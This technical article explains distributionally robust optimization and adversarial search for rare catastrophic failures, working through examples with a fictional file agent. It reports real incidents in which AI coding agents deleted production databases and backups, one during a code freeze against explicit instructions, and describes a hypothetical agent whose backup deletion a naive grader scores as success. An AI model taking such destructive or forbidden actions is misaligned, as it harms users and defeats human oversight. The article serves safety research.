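# Distributionally robust optimization and adversarial search for safety violations

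## Two meanings of "worst case" in training

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and adversarial search are both used to prepare machine-learning models for the "worst case", but the phrase means something different in each. DRO trains a model to keep its average error low under every data distribution in a chosen set. Adversarial search looks for individual inputs on which the model does something severely harmful, however rarely such inputs occur.

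Suppose a company runs an AI agent that has access to its users' files and handles a million requests a month. About 2% of the requests are in Welsh, and the agent often misreads those instructions or leaves the jobs half done. About once in a million requests, when somebody asks it to free up disk space, it deletes that person's backups. The "worst case" might mean a month in which half the requests are in Welsh because the company has expanded in Wales, or it might mean the deletion. An engineer can fix either problem without changing the other.

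The agent is fictional, but real agents have made similar deletions. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms, reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its backups in a single call to the cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The report relied on posts by the entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The figures in the example,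 including the one-in-a-million rate, are only illustrative.

### Loss, violation and severity

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model did on one input. The loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ is $\ell(\theta, x)$, which runs from 0 (the agent did the job perfectly) to 1 (complete failure). The *expected loss* is the average loss over the distribution $P$ of requests. If 2% of requests are in Welsh, and the agent's loss averages 0.60 on those and 0.10 on the rest, its expected loss is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.11.

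Developers do not know $P$ exactly. They have a sample of $n$ past requests, and the usual procedure, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on that sample:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i).$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model trained this way can perform worse than expected after release. If the training sample is too small, the model may overfit, doing well on the requests it trained on but worse on new requests of the same kind. The requests may also change after release, which is called *distribution shift*. For example, when the Welsh share of requests rises from 2% to 50%, the agent's expected loss rises from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the agent has not changed.

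The company has also trained a second version of the agent harder on Welsh, which made it somewhat worse at everything else. Its loss is 0.13 on ordinary requests and 0.20 on Welsh ones. On today's mix it averages about 0.131, so under ERM the company would choose the original. If half the requests are in Welsh, the second version averages 0.165, less than half the original's 0.35. Which version is better depends on which mixes of requests the company wants to be ready for, and DRO makes that choice explicit.

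These averages reveal little about the backups. The deletion has a weight of one in a million in the expected loss, so even the maximum loss of 1 would add only 0.000001 to the average. Its loss may also be lower than 1, because the user asked for disk space and a grader who checks only the free space will score the job as a success.

The safety literature therefore needs two more concepts. A *safety violation* is an output or action that breaks a stated safety requirement, whatever its training loss. Here the requirement might be "never delete backups without the user's confirmation". The botched Welsh requests can have a high loss without breaking any safety requirement. *Harm severity* measures how bad the consequences are, on a scale set independently of the loss. Deleting a user's backups without confirmation has low severity if the user still has the original files, but high severity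 if the disk holding those files fails the next morning.

### The two objectives

With these terms the two aims can stand side by side. DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta} \ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta, x)\right],$$

where the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ (many authors call it an ambiguity set) holds the distributions against which the developer wants protection. The inner maximum is the worst-case average loss. Adversarial search, for a given model, tries to

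$$\text{find } x \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{ such that } \ V(\theta, x) = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs the model might receive and $V$ equals 1 when a judge (a person, a program or another model) rules that the model has committed a violation.

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mix with a Welsh share between 2% and 50%, DRO selects the second version of the agent, whose worst-case average loss is 0.165. The company then knows that the expected loss cannot exceed 0.165 as long as the real mix stays inside the set and the losses within each language stay the same. MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), a set of machine learning lecture notes, gives the general result that the DRO objective is an upper limit on the test loss if the test distribution lies in the set. Adversarial search offers no such bound, but it can produce a particular request about disk space and a record of the agent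 deleting the backups.

The same lecture notes also describe a better-known kind of adversarial training, in which an attacker perturbs each training input within a small ball and the model minimizes the sum of the resulting losses. That method looks for bad individual inputs, but only close to inputs the developer already has, and it scores them by loss. A search for safety violations is not restricted to scoring by loss or to inputs near the training data, which may contain nothing like the request that causes a violation.

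The two objectives coincide at one extreme. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the nature of the DRO problem depends on the size of the uncertainty set. If the set contains only the true distribution, DRO minimizes ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution over the possible inputs, the maximizing $Q$ can put all its probability on a single input, and the worst-case average becomes the loss on the worst input. A large enough set would therefore, in principle, cover the disk-space request. It would have to be very large, because making the fatal request half of all requests multiplies its probability by 500,000, compared with 25 for Welsh. Even then, finding the maximizing input would remain a search problem, and because the maximum is over loss, enlarging the set would not reveal a deletion that the grader scores as a success.

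### Robust optimization

DRO predates modern machine learning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to order and knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that maximizes expected profit under the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance. In 1973 A. L. Soyster proposed a stricter approach, robust optimization, which uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst value of the unknown quantities within a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recount that researchers neglected Soyster's idea for some two decades, returned to it in the late 1990s, and then found it too conservative for many practical uses, because it treats every value in the set alike and considers only the most extreme. This criticism helped revive Scarf's approach, which Erick Delage and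 Yinyu Ye named distributionally robust optimization in a 2010 paper.

Modern DRO is therefore partly a deliberate move away from planning for the single worst event. This makes sense for a warehouse or a portfolio, where preparing for the most extreme conceivable demand wastes money every day and one bad day is survivable. The argument is much weaker when a single failure is not survivable, which is the case the safety literature started from.

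### Catastrophes before deployment

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. In his model, an agent collects reward over a series of episodes, and an oracle can look at any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, and judge whether it is catastrophic. Developers can consult the oracle during training but not while the agent is acting in the world, when there is no time for a review. Christiano scores a learning method by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the method earns if none occurs. High average reward therefore cannot offset a catastrophe, as it can when both are combined into one expected loss.

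The oracle should mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision given plausible observations that it should have been able to handle. A disk fire that destroys the backups, for example, does not count against the agent. This condition matters because Christiano assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that no such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, since the environment could then produce the bad outcome itself.

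With unlimited calls to the oracle, training is simple. Before each episode, the method runs the agent in every possible environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, the method adds that run to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. Christiano notes that this process converges for a competent learner. The difficulty is that the number of possible environments grows exponentially. He suggests training an adversary to propose environments instead, hoping that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. He did not think this could work on its own.

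*Online Learning 2* develops an idea from Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, for making the search practical. The post frames the idea as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", and learns how good each is only by trying it. Here an arm could be one candidate version of the file agent. During an exploration phase, the learner may try catastrophic arms because the trials take place in simulation or human overseers evaluate the results. It must then choose one arm to deploy.

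On input $x$, arm $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ of at most $b$ and carries a catastrophic risk $C(x,i)$ between 0 and 1. The learner maximizes the average of

$$M(x,i) = R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. With $\tau$ at one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units of reward. Suppose the learner wants, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an arm within $\epsilon$ of the best of $K$ arms. If it draws its test inputs from the deployment distribution $p$, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials of the order of

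$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The term $1/\tau$ makes this hopeless, and the reason is intuitive: ordinary traffic hardly ever contains the dangerous request.

Taylor's remedy is to measure risk on different inputs from those used to measure reward. For each arm there is a *risk distribution* $q_i$, which is the deployment distribution conditioned on that arm causing a catastrophe. The learner does not know it, but has a guess $\hat q_i$ that contains a "grain of truth": for some known constant $a$, the guess gives every input at least $1/a$ of the probability that $q_i$ gives it. In the example, the developers suspect that trouble lies somewhere among requests about storage, clean-up and old files, and they test those heavily. Each risk they observe gets a weight of $p(x)/\hat q_i(x)$, to correct for the fact that they went looking for it, and they cap the resulting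 penalty at $a(\epsilon+b)$. The cap does no damage, because an arm with an intolerable risk still incurs an average penalty of at least $\epsilon+b$. That leaves it at least $\epsilon$ worse than an arm that never causes a catastrophe, and the setup assumes that such an arm exists. The number of trials is now of the order of

$$\frac{K\,(b + a(\epsilon+b))^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

and $\tau$ has disappeared from it. Take $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\tau = 10^{-6}$ and $a = 100$. The squared term falls from about a trillion to about 12,300, a saving of some 80 million times.

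The guarantee now depends on $a$, and it is void if the developers' guess gives no weight to the disk-space request, because no finite $a$ then exists. *Online Learning 2* concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every input may be very hard to find, and that the method fails if the system can escape its simulation, since failures during exploration would then be real. A commenter observed that testing each arm repeatedly would lead to much the same conclusion. The reply was that this holds if the tests come from the guessed risk distribution, but that tests on randomly chosen inputs would not find rare catastrophes. The saving therefore comes from knowing roughly which inputs are risky.

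A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, removes the fixed distribution of inputs and the separation between exploration and deployment. An adversary sets the rewards and risks at every step, and the learner chooses how often to turn a step into a supervised trial. Over $T$ steps, both the number of trials and the shortfall against the best single arm grow in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, again with no dependence on the risk tolerance. This result requires another form of prior knowledge, which is an estimate of how often each arm requires checking. No estimate can be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor.

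Later theory suggests that such outside help is hard to avoid. Plaut et al. (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an algorithm either keeps consulting a mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate can fall towards zero when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has no mentor and must know when to abstain. They remark that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that every error is recoverable.

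Advocates of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) want to train against a whole set of distributions, such as all reweightings close to the training data or all mixtures of known groups, because a bound then covers every distribution in the set, including those nobody thought to test. Advocates of adversarial search want to find specific failures and train on them, because they are concerned with settings in which "a single failure could be catastrophic", as Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) put it in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Others regard both approaches as one game between a model and a learned adversary, in which choosing a distribution and choosing an attack are the same kind of move.

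## The case for training against a ball of nearby distributions

A developer who knows how the data will change can prepare for that change directly. If half of next year's requests will be in Welsh, she can use domain adaptation methods to give the Welsh examples half the weight in training. But Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the new distribution is usually unknown before the model is used on it, so nobody can collect data from it in advance. They propose choosing how large a change to prepare for without specifying its direction.

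If the distribution after release lies in the uncertainty set, the model's expected loss is at most the worst-case average loss over that set. DRO picks the model for which this upper limit is lowest. Duchi and Namkoong concede that DRO is not guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts other than the worst one, so it may do no better on the shift that actually happens.

### Measuring a shift

To use this argument, a developer needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Suppose $Q$ reweights $P$, and let $r(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ be the factor by which it multiplies the probability of input $x$. When the Welsh share of requests rises from 2% to 50%, $r$ is 25 for Welsh requests and about 0.51 for the others. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function of this factor,

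$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[f(r(x))\right], \qquad f(1) = 0,$$

and a divergence ball contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\|P) \le \rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the two most common choices: $f(t) = t \log t$, which yields the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, which yields the chi-square divergence. The Welsh shift has a KL divergence of 1.27 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and a chi-square divergence of 11.8. The chi-square figure is so much larger because squaring penalizes the factor of 25 heavily.

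A simple case will serve for all the calculations that follow. On 90% of requests a model has a loss of 0.2, and on the remaining 10% it has a loss of 2.0, so its mean loss is 0.38. (This loss has no ceiling at 1, which is normal for the logarithmic losses that developers use to train most models.)

### The KL ball, step by step

Let example $i$ have probability $p_i$, which is $1/n$ in a training sample of $n$, and loss $\ell_i$. The inner problem of DRO is to find the weights $q_i$ that

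$$\text{maximize } \sum_i q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \rho, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

It is easier to start with a price on divergence instead of a limit. For some $\lambda > 0$, consider maximizing

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \lambda \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Now define a particular set of weights, the *exponential tilt*:

$$q_i^{\lambda} = \frac{p_i \, e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j \, e^{\ell_j/\lambda}.$$

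Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\ell_i = \lambda \log Z + \lambda \log(q_i^\lambda / p_i)$. Substituting this for $\ell_i$ in the penalized objective turns it into

$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^{\lambda}).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same. The best choice is therefore $q = q^\lambda$, and the maximum is $\lambda \log Z$. This expression, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is called *log-sum-exp*.

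The limit $\rho$ now comes back in. For any weights inside the ball and any $\lambda$, the result above implies that $\sum_i q_i \ell_i \le \lambda \log Z + \lambda\rho$. Every $\lambda$ thus gives an upper bound, and the tightest one is exact:

$$\max_{q:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) \le \rho} \ \sum_i q_i \ell_i \ = \ \inf_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \lambda \log \sum_i p_i \, e^{\ell_i/\lambda} + \lambda \rho \right\}.$$

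The bound is exact because, at the $\lambda$ where the tilt has a divergence of exactly $\rho$, the tilt lies in the ball and reaches the bound. This *dual form* of the problem replaces a search over $n$ weights with a search over one number, so the method needs little enough computation to run on every training batch.

The number $\lambda$ is the *temperature*. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the divergence of the tilt from the original distribution grows as the inverse temperature $1/\lambda$ rises, at a rate equal to $1/\lambda$ times the variance of the tilted quantity. At an inverse temperature of zero the tilt returns the original distribution. At very low temperatures nearly all the weight goes to the examples with the highest loss. In the simple case:

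| Temperature | Weight on the hard 10% | Average loss under the tilt | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (ERM) | 10% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 1.99 | 2.25 |

At temperature 1, the easy requests get a weight proportional to $0.9\,e^{0.2} \approx 1.10$ and the hard ones $0.1\,e^{2} \approx 0.74$, so the hard share is 0.74/1.84, or 40%. The log-sum-exp is $\log 1.84 \approx 0.61$. Adding the penalty of 0.31 nats recovers the worst-case average of 0.92, as the dual form requires.

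A developer can fix either the temperature or the radius, and the choice matters when losses change. If the loss on the hard requests doubles to 4.0, a fixed temperature of 1 raises their weight from 40% to 83%. A fixed radius of 0.31 nats keeps their weight at 40%, because the divergence depends only on the weights. A temperature is in effect measured in units of loss, so a value that suits the start of training may be far too high by the end, when the losses have shrunk.

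### Chi-square and CVaR

The chi-square ball has an even simpler worst case. Let $\bar\ell$ be the mean loss under $P$ and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. For any reweighting with factor $r$, the change in expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)(\ell - \bar\ell)]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2]}\cdot\sigma$. It follows that

$$\max_{Q:\, \mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2] \le \rho} \ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ \le \ \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma .$$

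Equality holds when the weights $r = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,(\ell - \bar\ell)/\sigma$ are all nonnegative. In the simple case $\sigma$ is 0.54, so with $\rho = 1$ the worst-case average is 0.38 + 0.54 = 0.92. The weights are 4 for the hard requests and two thirds for the easy ones, so hard requests make up 40% of the reweighted distribution, almost the same share as under the KL tilt at temperature 1. At $\rho = 9$ the worst case consists only of hard requests, and its average is 2.0. For larger $\rho$ the formula overestimates the worst-case average. At $\rho = 16$ it gives 2.54, although no request has a loss above 2.0.

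*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) drops the penalty on large factors and puts a ceiling on them instead. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, no example's probability may rise by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. The worst 20% in the simple case contains all the hard requests and an equal number of easy ones, so the CVaR is (2.0 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1. Duchi and Namkoong write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \right\},$$

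where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. At the best threshold, $\eta = 0.2$, this gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.1 again. They show that it equals the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. This may be the most persuasive way to state the case for DRO. A model with a low CVaR at 20% does reasonably well on every fifth of its users, including fifths defined by a combination of age, dialect and software that nobody would have thought to check.

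Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, applied the KL and chi-square balls to language models. They divided each response into at most eight spans, computed a training loss for each, and reweighted the spans within a batch according to the worst case. For Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on 10,000 mathematics examples, this raised accuracy on the competition-style problems of MATH-500 by 4.4 percentage points over the same method without DRO. Training took 16–17% longer. On coding benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, the KL version gained 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench but lost 2.4 on HumanEval. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning matched the KL version's score on LiveCodeBench. Jin and colleagues aim for robustness to natural changes in wording, format and language, and treat defences against adversarial prompts as a separate line of work.

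### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

A divergence ball around a training sample contains only reweightings of that sample. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains why for the KL and chi-square cases: an input with zero probability under $P$ would need an infinite factor, and the divergence would be infinite too. A *Wasserstein ball* measures the cost of moving probability from one input to another. If $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$, the distance between two distributions is

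$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim M}\left[c(x, x')\right],$$

where $M$ ranges over all plans for turning $P$ into $Q$. A request with a typing error lies close to the correctly typed one, so the ball can include it even if nobody in the sample made that error.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this idea. Its dual form resembles the one for KL:

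$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ = \ \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim P}\Big[ \sup_{x} \big\{ \ell(\theta, x) - \gamma\, c(x, x_0) \big\} \Big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving an example. This dual involves a separate search around each example $x_0$ for a nearby input with a higher loss, whereas the KL dual has a log-sum-exp over the whole sample.

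If the loss is linear in the input, the result has a closed form that shows how the two kinds of ball differ. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss at example $i$, and let the cost be squared distance. The best move for that example has length $g_i/2\gamma$, and minimizing over $\gamma$ gives a worst-case average of

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}\,.$$

The chi-square and Wasserstein balls both add a penalty to the mean loss that is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$. The chi-square penalty is also proportional to the spread of the losses across requests, and the Wasserstein penalty to their sensitivity to small changes in each request. A model that does equally badly on every request, and whose loss does not depend on the exact wording, incurs neither penalty.

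In practice, Sinha and colleagues draw an example, take 15 steps of gradient ascent to find a worse version of it, and update the model on that version. This is a form of adversarial training, which usually lets every input move by up to a fixed distance. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, restate a known result that the usual form is also DRO, over a Wasserstein ball whose radius limits the largest single move. The ball that Sinha and colleagues use limits the average size of the moves, so a few inputs can move far if the others barely move. Both methods search around individual inputs, but training still minimizes an average loss.

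Wang and colleagues also soften the search by replacing the highest loss in each input's neighbourhood with a log-sum-exp over that neighbourhood, which they prove converges to the highest loss as the temperature falls to zero. The temperature therefore has the same role as in the KL ball, but it acts on inputs near each example instead of on the examples themselves.

The method of Sinha and colleagues certifies that, with high probability, the worst-case average loss over a ball around the *true* distribution is at most $\gamma\rho$, plus the average of the searched losses on the training sample, plus an error term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. To compute the bound reliably, $\gamma$ must be large enough relative to the curvature of the loss that each search has a single peak. This limits the method to small perturbations and smooth networks. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for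 networks with the common ReLU activation.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, every method they compared classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Their method held up best against small perturbations but did worse than the other methods against large ones. They acknowledge that the certificate's error term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they left that term out when they plotted the certificate against measured losses.

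Training against a Wasserstein ball does not prevent overfitting either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained image classifiers for 200 passes through the data and measured their accuracy under attack throughout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, standard adversarial training reached 52.9%, then fell to 45.2% by the end. Wasserstein DRO fell from 53.2% to 46.6%. The worst-case loss kept falling on the training images while it rose on new images.

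Liu and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, which a Wasserstein ball does not account for, so they add a second limit. After moving the examples, the adversary can also reweight them within a KL limit. Accuracy under attack then peaked at 52.0% and finished at 48.6%, a drop of 3.4 points instead of 6.6. On CIFAR-100, the drop went from 7.3 to 5.9 points. The final model improved, but the peak was lower than with plain Wasserstein DRO on both datasets, so a developer who stops training at the peak gains less than it would appear from the final scores. Against Auto-Attack, a stronger combination of four attacks, the new method scored 44.1% and plain Wasserstein DRO 42.8%.

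### Uniform performance and its price

Duchi and Namkoong studied what it costs, in data, to train against a divergence ball. They use a family of divergences in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. A small $k$ tolerates large factors $r$, so the ball is bigger and contains more extreme reweightings. Chi-square is the case $k = 2$ (with an extra factor of ½ in their definition), KL is the limit $k \to 1$, and CVaR corresponds to $k = \infty$. For every $k$ above 1, the worst-case average loss takes the form

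$$R_k(\theta) = \inf_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + c_k(\rho)\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} \Big\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

with $c_k(\rho) = (1 + k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. As with CVaR, only losses above a threshold $\eta$ count, and the power $k_*$ sets how much more the highest of them count. Preparing for a shift in the data and controlling the upper tail of the loss on today's data are therefore the same task.

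Their main theorem concerns a model trained on $n$ examples with bounded losses. With high probability, its worst-case average loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most an amount of the order of

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)} \log n .$$

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a lower bound that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no method can do much better in general. For $k = 2$ or more, the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving the error takes about four times as much data. For $k = 1.5$ it takes about eight times as much, and for $k = 1.1$ about two thousand times. The proof of the lower bound uses a loss that is almost always zero and occasionally large. A large ball can increase the weight of the rare event enough for it to dominate the result, so the developer has to estimate the probability of an event that the sample may hardly contain. This bound describes the hardest case,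 and for a fixed distribution, under regularity conditions, they recover the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ behaviour.

In a simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true boundary between the two classes. ERM had the lowest average loss when the boundary didn't move. As the rotation grew, the ranking reversed, until the most robust setting, $k = 1.5$, did best.

In a test on real images, the training set was mostly handwritten digits with a small share of typewritten ones. When 10% of the training images were typewritten, ERM misclassified 2.1% of typewritten test digits and DRO 0.6%. When the share was only 0.1%, or six images of each digit, the error was 12.1% with ERM and 10.4% with DRO. DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1–0.2 points. With no typewritten digits in training, DRO had none to reweight, and it reduced the error only slightly,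 from 17.4% to 16.8%. On the digit 6, it raised the error from 35.6% to 38.4%.

They also predicted crime rates in about 2,100 American communities. As the radius grew, the largest errors shrank and the median error rose slowly. In a test on photographs of 120 dog breeds, where a prediction counted as correct if the model's top five guesses included the right breed, accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% under ERM to 17%. But overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, whereas trading average performance for tail performance should have lowered it. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO was partly preventing overfitting in general, so the experiment favors the method but is weak evidence for their theory about tails.

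### Choosing the radius

These guarantees hold only for shifts inside the ball, and Duchi and Namkoong consider the lack of guidance on choosing the ball the most important limitation of their approach. How to choose the radius depends on its purpose.

If the developer is worried only about having too few examples, they can use statistics to choose the ball's radius. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) describes choosing a Wasserstein radius large enough that the ball around the sample contains the true distribution with high confidence. The DRO objective is then an upper confidence bound on the expected loss under the true distribution. For divergence balls, the radius can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the sample size $n$ grows.

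In high dimensions, this kind of confidence can require a very large ball. Liu and colleagues' guarantee, for example, requires a KL budget above $m \log(4/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number of small regions of size $\delta$ needed to cover the space of possible inputs. They argue that $m is manageable because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and they cite an estimate of about 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10. But even two regions per dimension would make $m$ about 67 million. With 50,000 training images, the budget would have to exceed 1,800 nats. They used 0.1, which is far too small for the guarantee to hold, though their experiments may still justify it.

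A larger sample does not help with a shift in the world, because last year's requests carry no information about how much next year's will differ. Somebody therefore has to choose a radius that stays fixed as the data grow. One approach is to base it on the smallest subpopulation worth protecting. MIT's lecture notes show that a chi-square ball of radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ covers every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group. This radius is larger than necessary. A group with share $\alpha$ has a factor $r$ of at most $1/\alpha$, so its chi-square divergence from the whole is at most $1/\alpha - 1$. For the Welsh requests, at 2%, a radius of 49 is enough, while the formula in the notes gives 2,401.

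Duchi and Namkoong suggest two rules of thumb for choosing $k$ and $\rho$. The first is to sort the training data by the value to be predicted, cut it into five equal groups, hold back a fifth of each, and pick the $k$ and $\rho$ whose model does best on its worst held-back group. The second is to tune both numbers on a small extra dataset from a population on which the model does worse than average. In a simulation with a continuous range of subpopulations, 100 such examples were enough for good results on a much rarer population that never appeared in training. Neither rule guarantees performance on distributions outside the ball it selects.

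Practitioners often choose a small radius. Jin and colleagues used 0.1 for chi-square and 0.01 for KL. In the simple case, those settings would raise the weight on the hard requests from 10% to about 19% and 14%, respectively. These shifts are much smaller than the ones that motivate the theory.

If the radius is too small, the bound is valid but doesn't cover the shifts that occur in deployment. Suppose the company has trained with a KL radius of 0.31 nats and has a guarantee that the average loss is at most 0.92 within that ball. If half the requests in a later month are hard, that month lies 0.51 nats from the training data, outside the ball, and its average loss is 1.1.

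If the radius is too large, the developer is again training against the single worst case. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) shows that no distribution can lie further from $p$ in KL divergence than $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in $p$. For a sample of a million equally weighted requests, this limit is 13.8 nats, and a ball of that radius contains every reweighting of the sample. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution over the possible inputs when its radius equals the greatest distance between any two of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that DRO then becomes classical robust optimization.

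The drawbacks appear well before that. In the test on dog breeds, accuracy on the breeds hardest for ERM improved up to a radius of 10 and then declined. When Liu and colleagues raised their KL budget from 0 to 0.2, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) addresses the problem in planning by applying a single radius to a weighted sum of transport cost and KL divergence, so that moving probability and concentrating it both count against the radius. A large radius also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, which tend to have high losses whatever the model does.

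This drawback comes largely from preparing for reweightings that will never occur, such as a month in which users send only the thousand strangest requests on file. A developer who can predict which groups of users might grow can exclude those reweightings.

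## The case for protecting the worst-off group

Welsh requests make up 2% of the company's data, so a month in which every request to the file agent is in Welsh has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from that data. A KL ball large enough to contain that month also contains a month made up of any other 2% of the requests on file, such as the ones an annotator mislabelled. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that such broad uncertainty sets can produce overly pessimistic models, which are optimized for implausible distributions.

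They use group DRO instead, an idea from earlier work that they applied to large neural networks. The developer names $m$ groups in the data. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \ : \ q_g \ge 0, \ \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

Any group may grow to 100% of the data or vanish, but the mix of examples inside each group stays the same. With two languages, the adversary controls a single number, the Welsh share. Because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, the worst-case average loss is simply the loss of the worst group:

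$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \max_{g} \ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].$$

Sagawa and colleagues define groups around *spurious correlations*, which are features that usually accompany the right answer without being the reason for it. In their main example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can score well by looking only at the background. Combining two kinds of bird with two backgrounds gives four groups, and such a classifier will do badly on waterbirds on land. The developer has to know the group of every training example, but the model can be used without this information.

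### The algorithm

Training alternates between two moves. Let $L_g$ be the average loss of group $g$ under the current model. The first move raises the weights of groups with high losses,

$$q_g^{(t)} = \frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\, e^{\nu L_g}}{\sum_h q_h^{(t-1)}\, e^{\nu L_h}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how fast the weights change. The second takes a gradient step on the weighted loss:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta \sum_g q_g^{(t)}\, \nabla L_g .$$

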